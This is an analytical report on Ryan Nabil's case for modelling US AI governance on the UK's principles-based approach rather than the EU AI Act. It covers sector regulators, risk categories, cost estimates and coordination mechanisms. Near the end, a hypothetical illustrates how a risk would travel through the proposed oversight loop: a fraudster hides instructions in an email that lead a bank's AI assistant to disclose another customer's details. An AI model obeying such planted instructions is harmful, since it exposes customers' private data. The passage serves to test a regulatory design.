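# Ryan Nabil's analysis of the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation

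## Nabil's writings and the British policy they discuss

Ryan Nabil is a technology policy analyst in Washington, D.C., who writes about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has recommended the British approach as a model for the United States. Under what it called a "pro-innovation" approach, the British government published a short list of principles and asked existing regulators, such as those for finance, medicines and data protection, to apply them to AI in their own fields. It did not pass a general AI law. Nabil thinks the United States should not copy the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a single statute whose obligations depend on how risky a system is.

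### Nabil's career and texts

Nabil earned an economics degree at Kenyon College and worked for three years at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, on subjects such as financial regulation and farm policy. After a master's degree in global affairs at Yale, he became a research fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), according to CEI's profile *Ryan Nabil*. CEI is a free-market think tank that campaigns for less regulation. By June 2023 he was directing technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation (NTUF), the research arm of a group that campaigns for lower taxes and calls itself the country's oldest taxpayer advocacy organisation.

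One would expect either employer to prefer light rules, but Nabil does not oppose all regulation. In 2025, he warned the Trump administration against treating every AI rule as harmful.

His main texts on AI policy, in order of date:

- 16 August 2021: in *The EU's Recently Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act Goes Too Far* (2021), an article for The National Interest, he urged American policymakers not to imitate the EU's draft law.
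- 2022: he wrote two studies for CEI, one to promote regulatory sandboxes (programmes in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision) and one to suggest changes to the American government's plan for AI research.
- 21 June 2023: Nabil's *Consultation Response to the UK Office for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was his evidence to the British government on its proposed framework.
- 7 July 2023: in his *Letter to the White House* (2023) he advised the Biden administration to adapt the British framework to American conditions.
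- 30 September 2023: his *Letter to the UN Secretary-General's Tech Envoy* (2023) was an argument against a global AI agency without a specific mandate.
- 2 February 2024, by the date in the National Taxpayers Union's list *Publications : Ryan Nabil*: he turned that letter into an article, *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, for the Yale Journal of International Affairs, which he had edited as a student.
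- 2024: in "Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes", a law review article of 54 pages in the Journal of Law, Economics & Policy, he examined designs for AI sandboxes.
- 21 February 2025: with *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* (2025) he answered a UN consultation on a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- 15 March 2025: *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance* (2025) was his updated version of the 2023 White House letter, for the Trump administration.

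Most of Nabil's writing on British AI policy is therefore advice to governments, and its form affects how much weight it can carry. The June 2023 response is a completed questionnaire, and Nabil answered many of the British government's questions with "Strongly agree" and no explanation. He gave his reasons two weeks later in the White House letter, where he was addressing whether the United States should follow Britain's approach, rather than whether Britain had chosen well for itself.

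### The 2022 policy paper

The British government first set out the approach on 18 July 2022, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). Britain had no law written specifically for AI at that point, but older laws on data protection, equality and financial services already covered many uses of it. The department thought these laws were hard to navigate, especially for small firms without lawyers. Two regulators might police the same use of AI for the same reason, while some risks might have no regulator. Regulators also had different powers, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could fine offenders but the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) could not.

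The department proposed six principles as a remedy. AI should be safe in use; technically secure and work as designed; suitably transparent and explainable; and fair. An identifiable person or company should be legally responsible for it, and people should be able to contest its results. Existing regulators would decide what each principle meant in their own field, including whether fairness was relevant there. The department wanted them to try guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter. But it accepted that a regulator might prohibit decisions nobody can explain in some high-risk settings, such as a tribunal where the accused has a right to challenge the logic of an accusation.

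The department also declined to write a single legal definition of AI. It named two characteristics of AI that make it hard to regulate and left the detail to regulators. AI systems are adaptive, meaning they learn from data, which can make their reasoning hard to explain. They are also autonomous, meaning they can act without a person's continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. The department saw no need for new legislation "at this stage" but did not rule it out.

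The UK's approach differed from the EU's in not relying on a statute. Ministers overstated the contrast in the UK government's press release *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation* when they described the EU as handing AI to "a central regulatory body", since the EU leaves much of the enforcement of its Act to national authorities.

Nabil does not appear to express a view on this 2022 paper in his 2023 and 2025 submissions, where the British document he cites is the 2023 white paper. His Yale article also refers to the white paper rather than the 2022 paper, and only to suggest that developing countries could use a similar framework for assessing AI risks.

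### The white paper and its five principles

More than 130 organisations and individuals responded to the 2022 paper. On 29 March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the government's fuller proposal, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), and opened the consultation that Nabil answered. The proposal kept the basic design. Regulators would still focus on how AI is used rather than on the technology itself, because the same chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises an article and when it gives medical advice. The main additions were central functions to coordinate the regulators and a plan to require them later to have due regard to the principles.

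The UK government merged safety with security, which brought the six principles down to five.

| Principle | What a regulator should do |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Judge how likely AI is to endanger people in its field and, where the risk warrants it, have firms test their systems regularly |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Get firms to tell people when, how and why they use AI, and to explain its decisions in as much detail as the risk calls for |
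| Fairness | Spell out what fairness means in its field, in line with equality, data protection and consumer law, and see that systems meet that standard |
| Accountability and governance | Make clear which company in the supply chain answers for what, and expect evidence such as records, impact assessments or audits |
| Contestability and redress | Explain how people can challenge a harmful AI decision, and press firms to offer them an easy way to do so |

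Some of these principles are weaker than they appear. The fifth created no new legal rights or routes to compensation, and regulators were only to clarify existing routes. The fourth no longer included the 2022 requirement that liability always rest with an identifiable legal person.

Nabil strongly agreed that the five principles would cover the risks of AI, and he asked for two changes. He wanted assurance that demands for explainability would not make AI less effective in areas such as encryption and medical diagnosis. The government had already mostly addressed this concern, since it wanted only "appropriate" explainability and told regulators to consider what was technically achievable. He also wanted innovation added as a separate principle. That would have changed the character of the list, because all five principles describe how a well-run AI system should behave, while innovation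 is a goal for the regulator. The government had included innovation among the qualities of the framework as a whole.

### Why the government did not legislate at first

Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, wrote in the foreword to the white paper that by legislating too early the government would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses". The department added that rigid requirements would make it harder to respond to later advances. It also wanted evidence before deciding on any statute, and it cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, who had warned against rushed regulation. The government also feared that a new AI regulator would cause confusion and clash with financial and medical regulators, who know their sectors.

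The worries about burdens and evidence are reasons to delay legislation, and they weaken as experience builds up. The point about expertise holds up better over time, but it isn't an argument against legislation itself, because Parliament could write the principles into law and still leave existing regulators to apply them. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked the legal basis to apply the principles, while industry strongly favoured starting without a statute. The government sided with industry for the initial period.

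The principles were still voluntary in the UK government's February 2024 guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles*. Some observers expected the Labour government elected in July 2024 to be more prescriptive, but the law firm Ashurst judged in *United Kingdom* (March 2025) that the mood favoured a light legislative touch. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation*, a critical piece from November 2025, still described the British position as non-statutory.

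Britain could choose its own approach to AI regulation because it had left the European Union. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so as a member Britain would have had to apply the AI Act. Donelan wrote that, having left, the country was "free to establish a regulatory approach" of its own. This freedom was not in itself a reason to have no AI law, since Britain could have written its own. The freedom is also limited, because British companies that sell AI systems in the EU must comply with the Act there, and data protection law inherited from EU membership governs much AI use within Britain.

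In his 2025 submission, Nabil sets out the Act's four categories of risk. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems, which include many used in education, employment and justice, must pass a conformity assessment, a check against requirements such as data quality and human oversight. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots are subject to transparency duties, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, including spam filters and most video games, are minimal risk. Nabil writes that developers of minimal-risk systems must comply with a code of conduct, but the Act makes such codes voluntary.

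### An AI investment adviser in the British system

To show how one product can fall under several regulators, Nabil imagines an AI tool that gives investment advice and handles its users' personal data. He lists the American bodies that might regulate it: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and state regulators. He omits the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main federal regulator of investment advisers. The British government used similar cases. In the 2022 paper it described a start-up that wanted to sell automated financial advice but held back because it did not know what compliance would cost. In the white paper it described a fictional insurer with an AI pricing tool, and named the ICO, the EHRC and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) as the regulators that could write joint guidance for it.

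A British company might build an app that asks customers about their income, savings and appetite for risk, then recommends funds to buy.

Giving personal investment advice is a regulated activity in Britain, so the company needs the FCA's authorisation before it can trade. The advice must suit the customer, whether a person or a program produces it. In applying the principles, the FCA might ask how the company tested the model, whether it still works when markets fall, and which manager is responsible for its mistakes. It would also want customers to have a working complaints process. In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) update*, a reply to the government's framework, the FCA said it was focused on how firms can adopt AI safely and responsibly. If the company is a bank, it also answers to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of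 banks and insurers.

Because the app uses personal data, the company also has to deal with the ICO. The ICO would ask whether customers know what happens to their information and whether the company uses it fairly. It would look more closely if the app went beyond advice and moved customers' money without a person checking, since data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions. The company could consult guidance on explaining AI decisions that the ICO issued in 2021 with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

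The EHRC would be concerned about discrimination. If the app steered women or members of an ethnic minority towards worse investments, the company might have breached the Equality Act 2010.

At this point two of the regulators' demands can conflict. To find out whether the app treats ethnic groups differently, the company may need to know its customers' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The UK government recognised this kind of conflict in the white paper and left regulators to weigh one principle against another. With joint guidance from the FCA, the ICO and the EHRC, the company would know what to do. The government planned in the white paper to encourage the regulators to write such guidance, but they had no duty to do so. Without it, the company has to reconcile three sets of rules by itself, much as the start-up of 2022 did. The principles also add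 no legal obligations, so the company breaks no law if it meets its duties under financial, data protection and equality law but ignores the rest of a principle.

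## Why Nabil prefers the British approach to the EU AI Act

The July 2023 letter to the White House, which Nabil titled *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), and the March 2025 submission make the same case for the British approach, with some changes of wording. The argument has five steps:

1. The danger of an AI system depends on what people use it for, so governments should write rules for uses of AI rather than for the technology.
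2. Every risky sector also contains harmless uses. If a statute labels the whole sector high-risk, the harmless uses carry the same burdens as the dangerous ones.
3. Legislators cannot predict how people will use AI in ten years, so a list of risky uses written today will go out of date.
4. Common-law countries, where judges' rulings develop the law, can set broad principles and leave the detail to regulators and courts.
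5. The American legal system resembles the English one, so Britain is a better model for the United States than the EU is.

Nabil contrasts AI, which already has uses in hospitals, shops and banks, with atomic energy and space technology, which matter to only a few industries. He adds that rules based on how a technology is used can also cover later technologies, such as quantum computing, without a new statute for each.

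But the EU also regulates AI mainly by use. The AI Act lists high-risk systems by purpose, such as screening job applicants, and only its rules for general-purpose models depend on what the technology can do. The disagreement is about who decides which uses are risky, and when. In the EU the legislature decided in advance, while in Britain each regulator decides as cases come up.

### Cosmetic flaws in a nuclear plant

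Nabil's main example of a low-risk use of AI in a dangerous place is checking a nuclear plant for surface damage. He writes that AI used to optimise the plant's operations carries significant risk, but AI that looks for surface damage carries much less. He says that under the EU's rules "all AI-enabled tasks" involved in running critical infrastructure count as high-risk.

The Act treats only some AI used in critical infrastructure as high-risk. Its Annex III lists particular uses under eight headings, one of which is critical infrastructure. For electricity supply, the list covers only AI intended as a safety component. Gikay explains in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (2024) that this means a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A camera system that spots scratched paint does neither, so it is not high-risk.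 Software that helps run a reactor could endanger people if it failed, so it probably is. The Act therefore separates the two uses much as Nabil would. A system that operators rely on to find cracks is harder to classify, since a missed crack might be dangerous, but such flaws are not cosmetic.

The European Commission's 2021 draft had the same restriction to safety components, so Nabil's description was wrong from the start. His source in both letters is a law firm's November 2021 note on the draft, which he did not replace after the EU adopted the final text.

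He also overlooks an exemption that negotiators added after his first letter. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished
- it flags departures from earlier patterns of decision-making
- it prepares the ground for an assessment

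Software that files job applications by date would probably qualify for the exemption, even though recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. Systems that profile people never qualify. Companies judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, which Amnesty International called a "dangerous loophole". In 2023 Nabil wrote that low-risk uses in these sectors would be subject to stricter rules, but in 2025 he softened this to "potentially" subject.

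Gikay, a lecturer in AI and law at Brunel University London, gives a better example of the problem Nabil describes. A delivery robot in a warehouse follows fixed routes and meets few people, while the same robot on a city street might hit someone. The Act classifies the robot by which product law covers it, which can depend on whether it has a seat, how many wheels it has and whether it exceeds 25 kilometres an hour. If the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the robot, the Act classes it as high-risk in both places.

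Uncertainty about the categories also burdens companies. Grady and Nuthi report in *The EU Should Learn From How the UK Regulates AI* that, in a 2023 study of more than 100 business AI systems, 18% were clearly high-risk and another 40% might have been. The Commission had expected 5 to 15%. The study came before the final text and its exemption, so the shares may be different now. Still, a company that cannot tell whether it is covered may pay for legal advice or drop a product, even if it turns out not to be covered.

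### Online language tests

Nabil's other main example is language testing. In his 2021 article, he complained that the draft would cover an English test from the language app Duolingo. By 2023, he had extended the complaint to online language tests in general. He wrote that they would face the same compliance standards as medical diagnostics and critical infrastructure, although they are often much cheaper and easier to take than established tests such as TOEFL and IELTS.

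He is probably right that the Act covers them. The draft mentioned tests commonly required for admission to educational institutions. The adopted text is worded differently but includes AI used to decide admissions or to evaluate what people have learned. If universities rely on an AI-generated score, the scoring system very likely falls under one of these uses. The exemption would be hard to claim because grading a person's ability is more than a procedural task and may count as profiling. A practice quiz in the same app would probably fall outside the rules.

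All high-risk systems must meet the same basic requirements, but the conformity assessment differs. Under Article 43, the company behind a language test checks its own system against the requirements. The same is true for critical infrastructure, so that part of Nabil's comparison holds. Diagnostic software faces a stricter procedure than a language test because it usually counts as a medical device. An independent body normally has to assess it under medical device law, which has its own requirements.

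Nabil also assumes that these tests are low-risk. They are useful because they are cheap and accessible, but a scoring model that marks down speakers with a certain accent could deprive many applicants of a university place. The EU put admissions on its high-risk list because such decisions can shape a person's education and career. Even if the requirements are excessive for a language test, a faulty test does real harm.

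### Uses that lawmakers cannot foresee

Nabil points out that few people could have predicted the spread of generative AI even five years earlier. The Act's history supports his point. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the Council and the Parliament had to add one during the negotiations.

Nabil's letters show how hard prediction is. In 2023 he wrote that better risk monitoring would calm fears of "overhyped threats to human existence" from superintelligent AI, which he said was at least several decades away. He removed that passage in 2025.

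The EU AI Act lets the Commission add or remove high-risk uses through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Gikay thinks this is inadequate because the Commission can add uses only under the eight existing headings, and the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission may also lack the political will to act.

Nabil worries mostly that the EU AI Act's fixed list of high-risk uses will burden harmless products, but Gikay shows that the list can also miss dangerous ones. For example, an AI system that a bank uses to detect money laundering might single out customers by religion or origin. It probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because the bank is meeting its own legal duty rather than acting for the police. The list also omits tools that predict migration flows, though a government could use them to stop people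 from reaching its border.

Gikay proposes defining high-risk AI by a general principle, such as a likely adverse effect on the public interest, with a non-exhaustive list of examples. Regulators would issue guidance and courts would settle disputes. This would address Nabil's objection to fixed lists, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether their systems count as high-risk.

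Gikay also thinks governments should wait for evidence of actual harm before they tighten rules, and uses police facial recognition as an example. A review of six trials by London's Metropolitan Police found that only 19% of matches were correct. But Gikay reports that by the end of 2023, after seven years of use, British police had not wrongly arrested anyone because of a live facial recognition error, since officers check each alert. The example shows that safeguards can make an inaccurate tool less harmful. It supports waiting in general less strongly, because wrongful arrests are easy to notice, while people may never learn that an algorithm unfairly denied them a loan.

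Gikay prefers gradual change and so, like Nabil, favours the British approach over the EU's. But Gikay thinks the British government "takes flexibility to the extreme" by giving regulators no legal duty to apply the principles. Some regulators might write detailed rules while others do nothing. Gikay considers the framework "critically inadequate" without a statutory basis. Gikay wants secondary legislation, which ministers can change faster than an act of Parliament, and a central AI authority to monitor the regulators. The lack of a legal duty also affects Nabil's argument, because regulators' freedom to respond to new risks protects the public only if they use it.

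### Common law and civil law

Civil-law countries such as France and Germany rely on detailed legal codes. Nabil sees the AI Act as a product of that tradition, since its drafters tried to predict risks and set the rules in advance. In Britain, he writes, the courts would clarify how existing statutes apply to AI, and the government could update the rules for a sector when necessary.

He also attributes the EU's choice of a single comprehensive law to its legislative procedure. In 2023 he wrote that a law like the AI Act needed the agreement of all 27 member states, so it made sense to pass one law instead of many. In 2025 he corrected the requirement to a qualified majority of at least 15 states, followed by a simple majority in the European Parliament. (The 15 states must also represent 65% of the EU's population.) The correction weakens his explanation, because separate laws are easier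 to pass when they do not need unanimity. The EU already has separate laws for medical devices, machinery, toys and lifts.

Gikay traces the Act's rigid categories to those product laws. The Commission did not want to disrupt the laws, so it built the high-risk category around products they already covered and added a list of other uses. The EU has also shown that it can legislate by principle. Its data protection law requires organisations to assess any processing of personal data likely to create a high risk, and gives only examples of such processing.

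Other countries do not fit the legal-traditions argument well either. Nabil praises the light-touch approaches of Japan and Switzerland, which both have civil-law systems. Nabil also observed in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (2024) that civil-law countries in Europe appeared to be leading on AI sandboxes, although common-law countries had pioneered sandboxes for finance.

The role Nabil gives to courts raises a further difficulty, because British judges can interpret data protection or equality law in a case about AI but cannot enforce the five principles while those have no legal force. He seems to recognise this for the United States, where he wants Congress to give the principles a statutory basis and to make innovation a legal duty for regulators. His American version would be closer to what Gikay wants for Britain than to what the British government proposed in 2023.

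Leaving detail to regulators has also become riskier in the United States. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. If Congress passed only broad principles, companies could challenge an agency's interpretation, and judges would decide for themselves what the principles mean. Nabil does not discuss the ruling in his 2025 submission.

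The stronger reason to see Britain as a model is that the United States already has specialised regulators for finance, medicines and consumer protection. It could ask them to cover AI without creating a new body, whatever its legal tradition.

### The cost figures from 2021

Nabil cited figures against the EU's proposal only in his 2021 article for The National Interest. He wrote that the proposal could cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by 20%, and that a smaller firm with one high-risk product could face compliance costs of up to €400,000. He also wrote that the affected sectors make up 35% of the EU's GDP, but that figure covers everything those sectors produce, not just the part that depends on high-risk AI.

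Assuming an average profit margin of 10%, he concluded that the law would reduce smaller firms' profits on such products by 40%. The calculation works for a firm with a turnover of €10 million, whose profit would be €1 million. That is the top of the range he gives, since he defines these firms as having up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. At other sizes the result is very different:

| Turnover | Profit at a 10% margin | €400,000 as a share of profit |
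|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €100,000 | 400% |
| €4 million | €400,000 | 100% |
| €10 million | €1 million | 40% |
| €50 million | €5 million | 8% |

Nabil's assumptions therefore imply a worse outcome for most small firms than he reported, but a much milder one for medium-sized firms, which the EU also counts as SMEs. He also compares a largely one-time cost with a single year's profit, and he uses the maximum cost, which not every firm would face.

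Nabil attributed the €400,000 to "EU estimates". All three figures appear in Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, for a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation. The report, *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), drew on the Commission's impact assessment, but the estimates were the Center's own. Grady and Nuthi, who in 2023 urged the EU to follow Britain, also wrote for the Center, so their support and Nabil's figures do not come from independent sources.

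The Commission disputed the figures. Much of the €400,000 would pay for a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping a product up to standard. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. A spokesperson told Tech Monitor that companies had to make their products accurate anyway to sell them. Mueller replied that if this were true, there would be less need for the law. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will.

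Both sides have a point. The law costs little for companies that already do what it requires, but it changes those companies least. A start-up without a quality management system could well have to pay hundreds of thousands of euros. Gikay cites a separate estimate of €193,000 to €330,000, from a paper by the machine-tool industry.

The economy-wide total is less certain because it depends on how many systems are high-risk. If the cost per system stays the same, the total triples if 15% of systems are high-risk rather than 5%. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that had led the study behind the Commission's assessment, responded to the headlines about the Center's figures. Haataja and Bryson examined the costs for individual organisations and found points that the Commission needed to explain further. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports that the industry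 group DIGITALEUROPE later put compliance costs at €3.3 billion a year. Over five years that would be €16.5 billion, about half the Center's figure, even though the group wanted the EU to postpone the rules.

Nabil did not repeat the numbers in 2023 or 2025, although he still cited the 2021 article. There is also little evidence that the British approach has benefited the economy. In 2026, City AM's *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* reported that British ministers had resisted closer alignment with the AI Act. A person briefed on the discussions said that Britain's looser approach "is seen to have attracted investment", which is evidence of what officials believed rather than of the investment itself.

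### How Nabil's view of the EU changed

In 2021 Nabil praised America's "hands-off approach" as more innovative than the EU's. By 2025 he thought the federal government had been right to avoid a comprehensive AI law but had fallen behind in developing any coherent approach. He warned that if Republicans saw every AI rule as bad, which he called "binary thinking", the states would pass a patchwork of laws and the risk of misuse would grow.

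Nabil also became more generous to the EU. In 2023 he called its method of assessing risk "one-size-fits-all" and restrictive. In 2025 he dropped "one-size-fits-all" from that passage and described the EU's approach as "well-informed" and detailed. He credited the EU and Britain with more deliberate, long-term lawmaking than the United States. This gave him a new argument against putting a fixed list in an American statute, since Congress would be less likely to keep it up to date.

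Some of his criticism of the Act was outdated. In 2025 he still objected to its "vague and overly broad definition of AI", and cited complaints that German companies, politicians and others had made about drafts between 2021 and 2023. In 2021 he had objected that the definition included ordinary statistical methods, but the final version refers to autonomy and adaptiveness instead of listing techniques. The British government had chosen the same two characteristics in 2022.

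### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. In June 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the law.

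One reason was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The amending law also simplified some duties for smaller organisations and banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

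The delay supports Nabil's general view that a detailed law for the whole economy is hard to put into practice. It gives little support to his more specific objections, because the EU postponed the rules but kept the idea of a fixed list. The new bans partly support him, since legislators had not included these uses in 2024, but they also show that the EU could amend the Act within two years.

Some critics of the Act wanted the changes to go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called them "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only gained time. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) recommended a more sector-specific approach to overlapping rules. This is close to Nabil's position, but the brief's aim was to keep the Act's protections for fundamental rights.

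The delay also means that nobody can yet check the cost estimates against experience. The five years covered by the Center's 2021 forecast ended in the summer of 2026, before any company had to comply with the high-risk rules.

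## How separate regulators would be kept consistent and new risks found

If every regulator interprets the same five principles for itself, two regulators may give the same company conflicting instructions. Nabil calls this "a central challenge" of a principles-based approach. He expects it to create uncertainty in the market and to cause the most trouble for products overseen by several regulators, such as the AI investment adviser in his example. He proposes most of his remedies in his June 2023 answers to the British government.

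### A legal duty to consider the principles

The UK government planned to begin with voluntary principles and later give regulators a statutory duty to have due regard to them. A regulator would have to show that it had taken each principle into account, but it could still decide that its sector needed no action. The government said it would not introduce the duty if the voluntary period showed it was unnecessary.

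Nabil strongly agreed with the duty and added that a statutory basis for the principles could help stop regulators from diverging. Two weeks later, in his White House letter, he presented Britain's "non-statutory AI framework" as the better model for the United States, then wrote that Congress would have to give an American version a statutory basis.

These positions mostly fit together. Nabil objects to statutes that fix in advance which uses of AI are risky, and a duty to consider general principles leaves that judgement to regulators. But Britain started without a statute to test the principles before putting them into law. If an American framework cannot work until Congress acts, the United States loses that trial period, and Nabil doesn't say what would replace it.

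The duty would also do less for consistency than he suggests. The data protection and equality regulators could both think hard about fairness and still disagree about whether a company should collect data on its customers' ethnicity. The duty might not even make regulators pay much attention. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, warned in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that a regulator could satisfy a bare duty to "have regard" by simply stating that it had done so. The institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set targets and to publish data on it, which would at least expose a regulator that was doing nothing.

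### Innovation as a legal duty

Nabil wanted innovation to be a statutory duty as well as a sixth principle. In the White House letter, he wrote that regulators should weigh the benefits lost to slower innovation alongside the risks of AI. His concern is reasonable because the public blames a regulator for a product that hurts someone but rarely notices a useful product that never appeared. British regulators had similarly told the UK government that risk assessments should include the failure to use AI.

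Britain already had a similar duty under the Deregulation Act 2015, which requires many regulators to consider economic growth. Open Rights Group (2022), which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, pointed out that under the official guidance on that duty, regulators should also deal with rule-breaking because it harms honest competitors. A duty to promote innovation therefore need not mean lenient enforcement.

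Nabil does not say whether regulators should put innovation or protection first when the two conflict. When Parliament gave the FCA an objective to support growth in 2023, it ranked that objective below protecting consumers and markets. The issue became more pressing after the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons published a warning that, under the plan, regulators who put rights ahead of innovation might be "sidelined and overridden".

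### Settling conflicts and sharing experts

If regulators issue contradictory guidance, Nabil would give an existing or new body powers to review it and "help resolve the issue". He does not name the body or say whether regulators would have to obey it. Companies might still face contradictory guidance if the body could only advise. But if it could overrule the ICO, it would in effect be reinterpreting data protection law, which is ultimately a matter for the courts.

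The obvious candidate for coordinating the regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. According to *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment of the white paper by Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), the ICO, the competition authority and the communications regulator founded the forum in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. The EHRC is not a member, so the forum could not settle the dispute over customers' ethnicity without involving a non-member. The UK government noted that the forum was not created to support the whole AI framework.

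Nabil also strongly supported a shared pool of AI experts for regulators. Most respondents to the consultation agreed, but in February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose a £10 million fund instead. Regulators had told the department that they needed tools and skills for their own fields, and support that respected their independence. The fund probably suits individual regulators better, but a shared team might have made them more consistent by giving them all similar advice.

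### Compensation through existing law

Nabil opposed a new legal route for people harmed by AI. He preferred existing statutes, updated where necessary, so that the same rules would cover AI and other new technologies. He "somewhat" agreed that the current routes were adequate, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that most respondents thought they were not.

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked the law firm AWO to test existing protections on three imagined cases. The table gives the firm's main findings.

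| Question | AI manages workers' shifts | AI analyses biometric data for a mortgage | AI chatbot advises benefit claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium chance | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove it? | Low to medium chance | Poor chance | Poor chance |
| Does the law give a right to redress? | For some harms | Yes, a good one | For some harms |
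| Is that right practical to use? | No | Yes, through a free ombudsman | Yes, through appeals and an ombudsman |

Existing law works best for the mortgage applicant, who has a strong regulator and a free complaints service. The worker may have to go to court. Updating the statutes, which Nabil allows for, could give the worker better rights but would not by itself provide a cheap way to enforce them. The institute therefore suggested that the government try out an AI ombudsman. In all three cases, people would also struggle to find out that AI had harmed them.

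Another risk of relying on existing law is that Parliament may weaken it. The institute and Open Rights Group objected to a Conservative bill that would have loosened the limits on fully automated decisions. The bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened those limits.

### The central functions

In the white paper, the UK government gave itself seven tasks to hold the system together:

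- monitor whether the framework is working
- help regulators apply the principles coherently
- keep a register of AI risks across the economy
- help innovators bring products to market
- inform businesses and the public
- watch for new developments in AI
- keep the framework compatible with foreign rules

The government would carry out these tasks itself at first, and might later hand them to a more independent body. It expected and accepted some differences between regulators, and planned to step in when those differences significantly affected innovation. Under that wording, it might not step in over a conflict that confused consumers but didn't slow any company.

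Nabil strongly agreed with the central functions but wanted the government to also track laws in neighbouring fields such as privacy and competition, the successes and failures of other countries' AI rules, and problems in sandboxes that several regulators supervise together. He also thought groups of experts from different organisations, rather than one organisation, should carry out the functions. Such groups could give broad advice but would be poorly suited to ruling on a dispute between two regulators.

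Nabil adapted all seven tasks for the United States with few changes. The 2025 version keeps them, but its list of main recommendations no longer includes preventing regulatory fragmentation or developing risk assessment frameworks. Roberts and colleagues thought the British functions "sound promising on paper" but found little detail about their structure or resources. Nabil's version also gives little detail about these and has no budget or staffing plan.

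### How a new risk would travel through Nabil's system

Nabil designed a feedback loop with four participants:

1. Congress and the federal government set the framework and decide which risks to tolerate, regulate or prioritise.
2. A central risk body looks for new risks, advises regulators on technical questions and recommends which of them should act.
3. Sector regulators write guidance, enforce it and report on how well it works.
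4. Businesses follow the guidance and tell the regulator and the central body when it fails.

In 2023, Nabil wanted the central body to consist of experts, officials and business representatives who were independent of the sector regulators. In the 2025 version, he specified scientific and technological experts and called only the business representatives "independent".

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. An employee discovers that a fraudster can make the assistant reveal another customer's details by hiding instructions in an email. The bank has followed all its regulator's guidance, so it reports the failure to the regulator and the central body. The regulator warns other banks. The central body finds that hospitals and airlines use assistants built on the same model, adds the weakness to its risk register and advises those industries' regulators to act. If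 the weakness is in the model itself and no regulator has authority over its developer, the central body tells Congress. Congress can then change the law, regulators can write new guidance, and businesses can report whether it works.

The bank is the first weak point because Nabil asks businesses to provide information "as necessary and appropriate", which lets them withhold information about a failure that could bring a fine or bad publicity. A legal duty to report serious failures, with some protection for firms that do, would help.

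The process could also stall because the central body can only make recommendations. A regulator may say that the problem is outside its powers or that it has more urgent work. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw the same danger in Britain and called for a formal process in which regulators report poorly managed risks and the government has to respond. Nabil's design includes no deadline or obligation to respond.

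Congress is likely to be the slowest step. The UK government argued that Britain's parliamentary system "reliably allows" targeted new measures, and a British government with a majority can usually pass its bills, but an American president often faces a divided Congress. In 2025, Nabil used the weakness he saw in American lawmaking as an argument against a fixed list of risks. That weakness also counts against a system that needs Congress whenever a risk falls outside existing powers. The loop should work much better for risks that an agency can already address.

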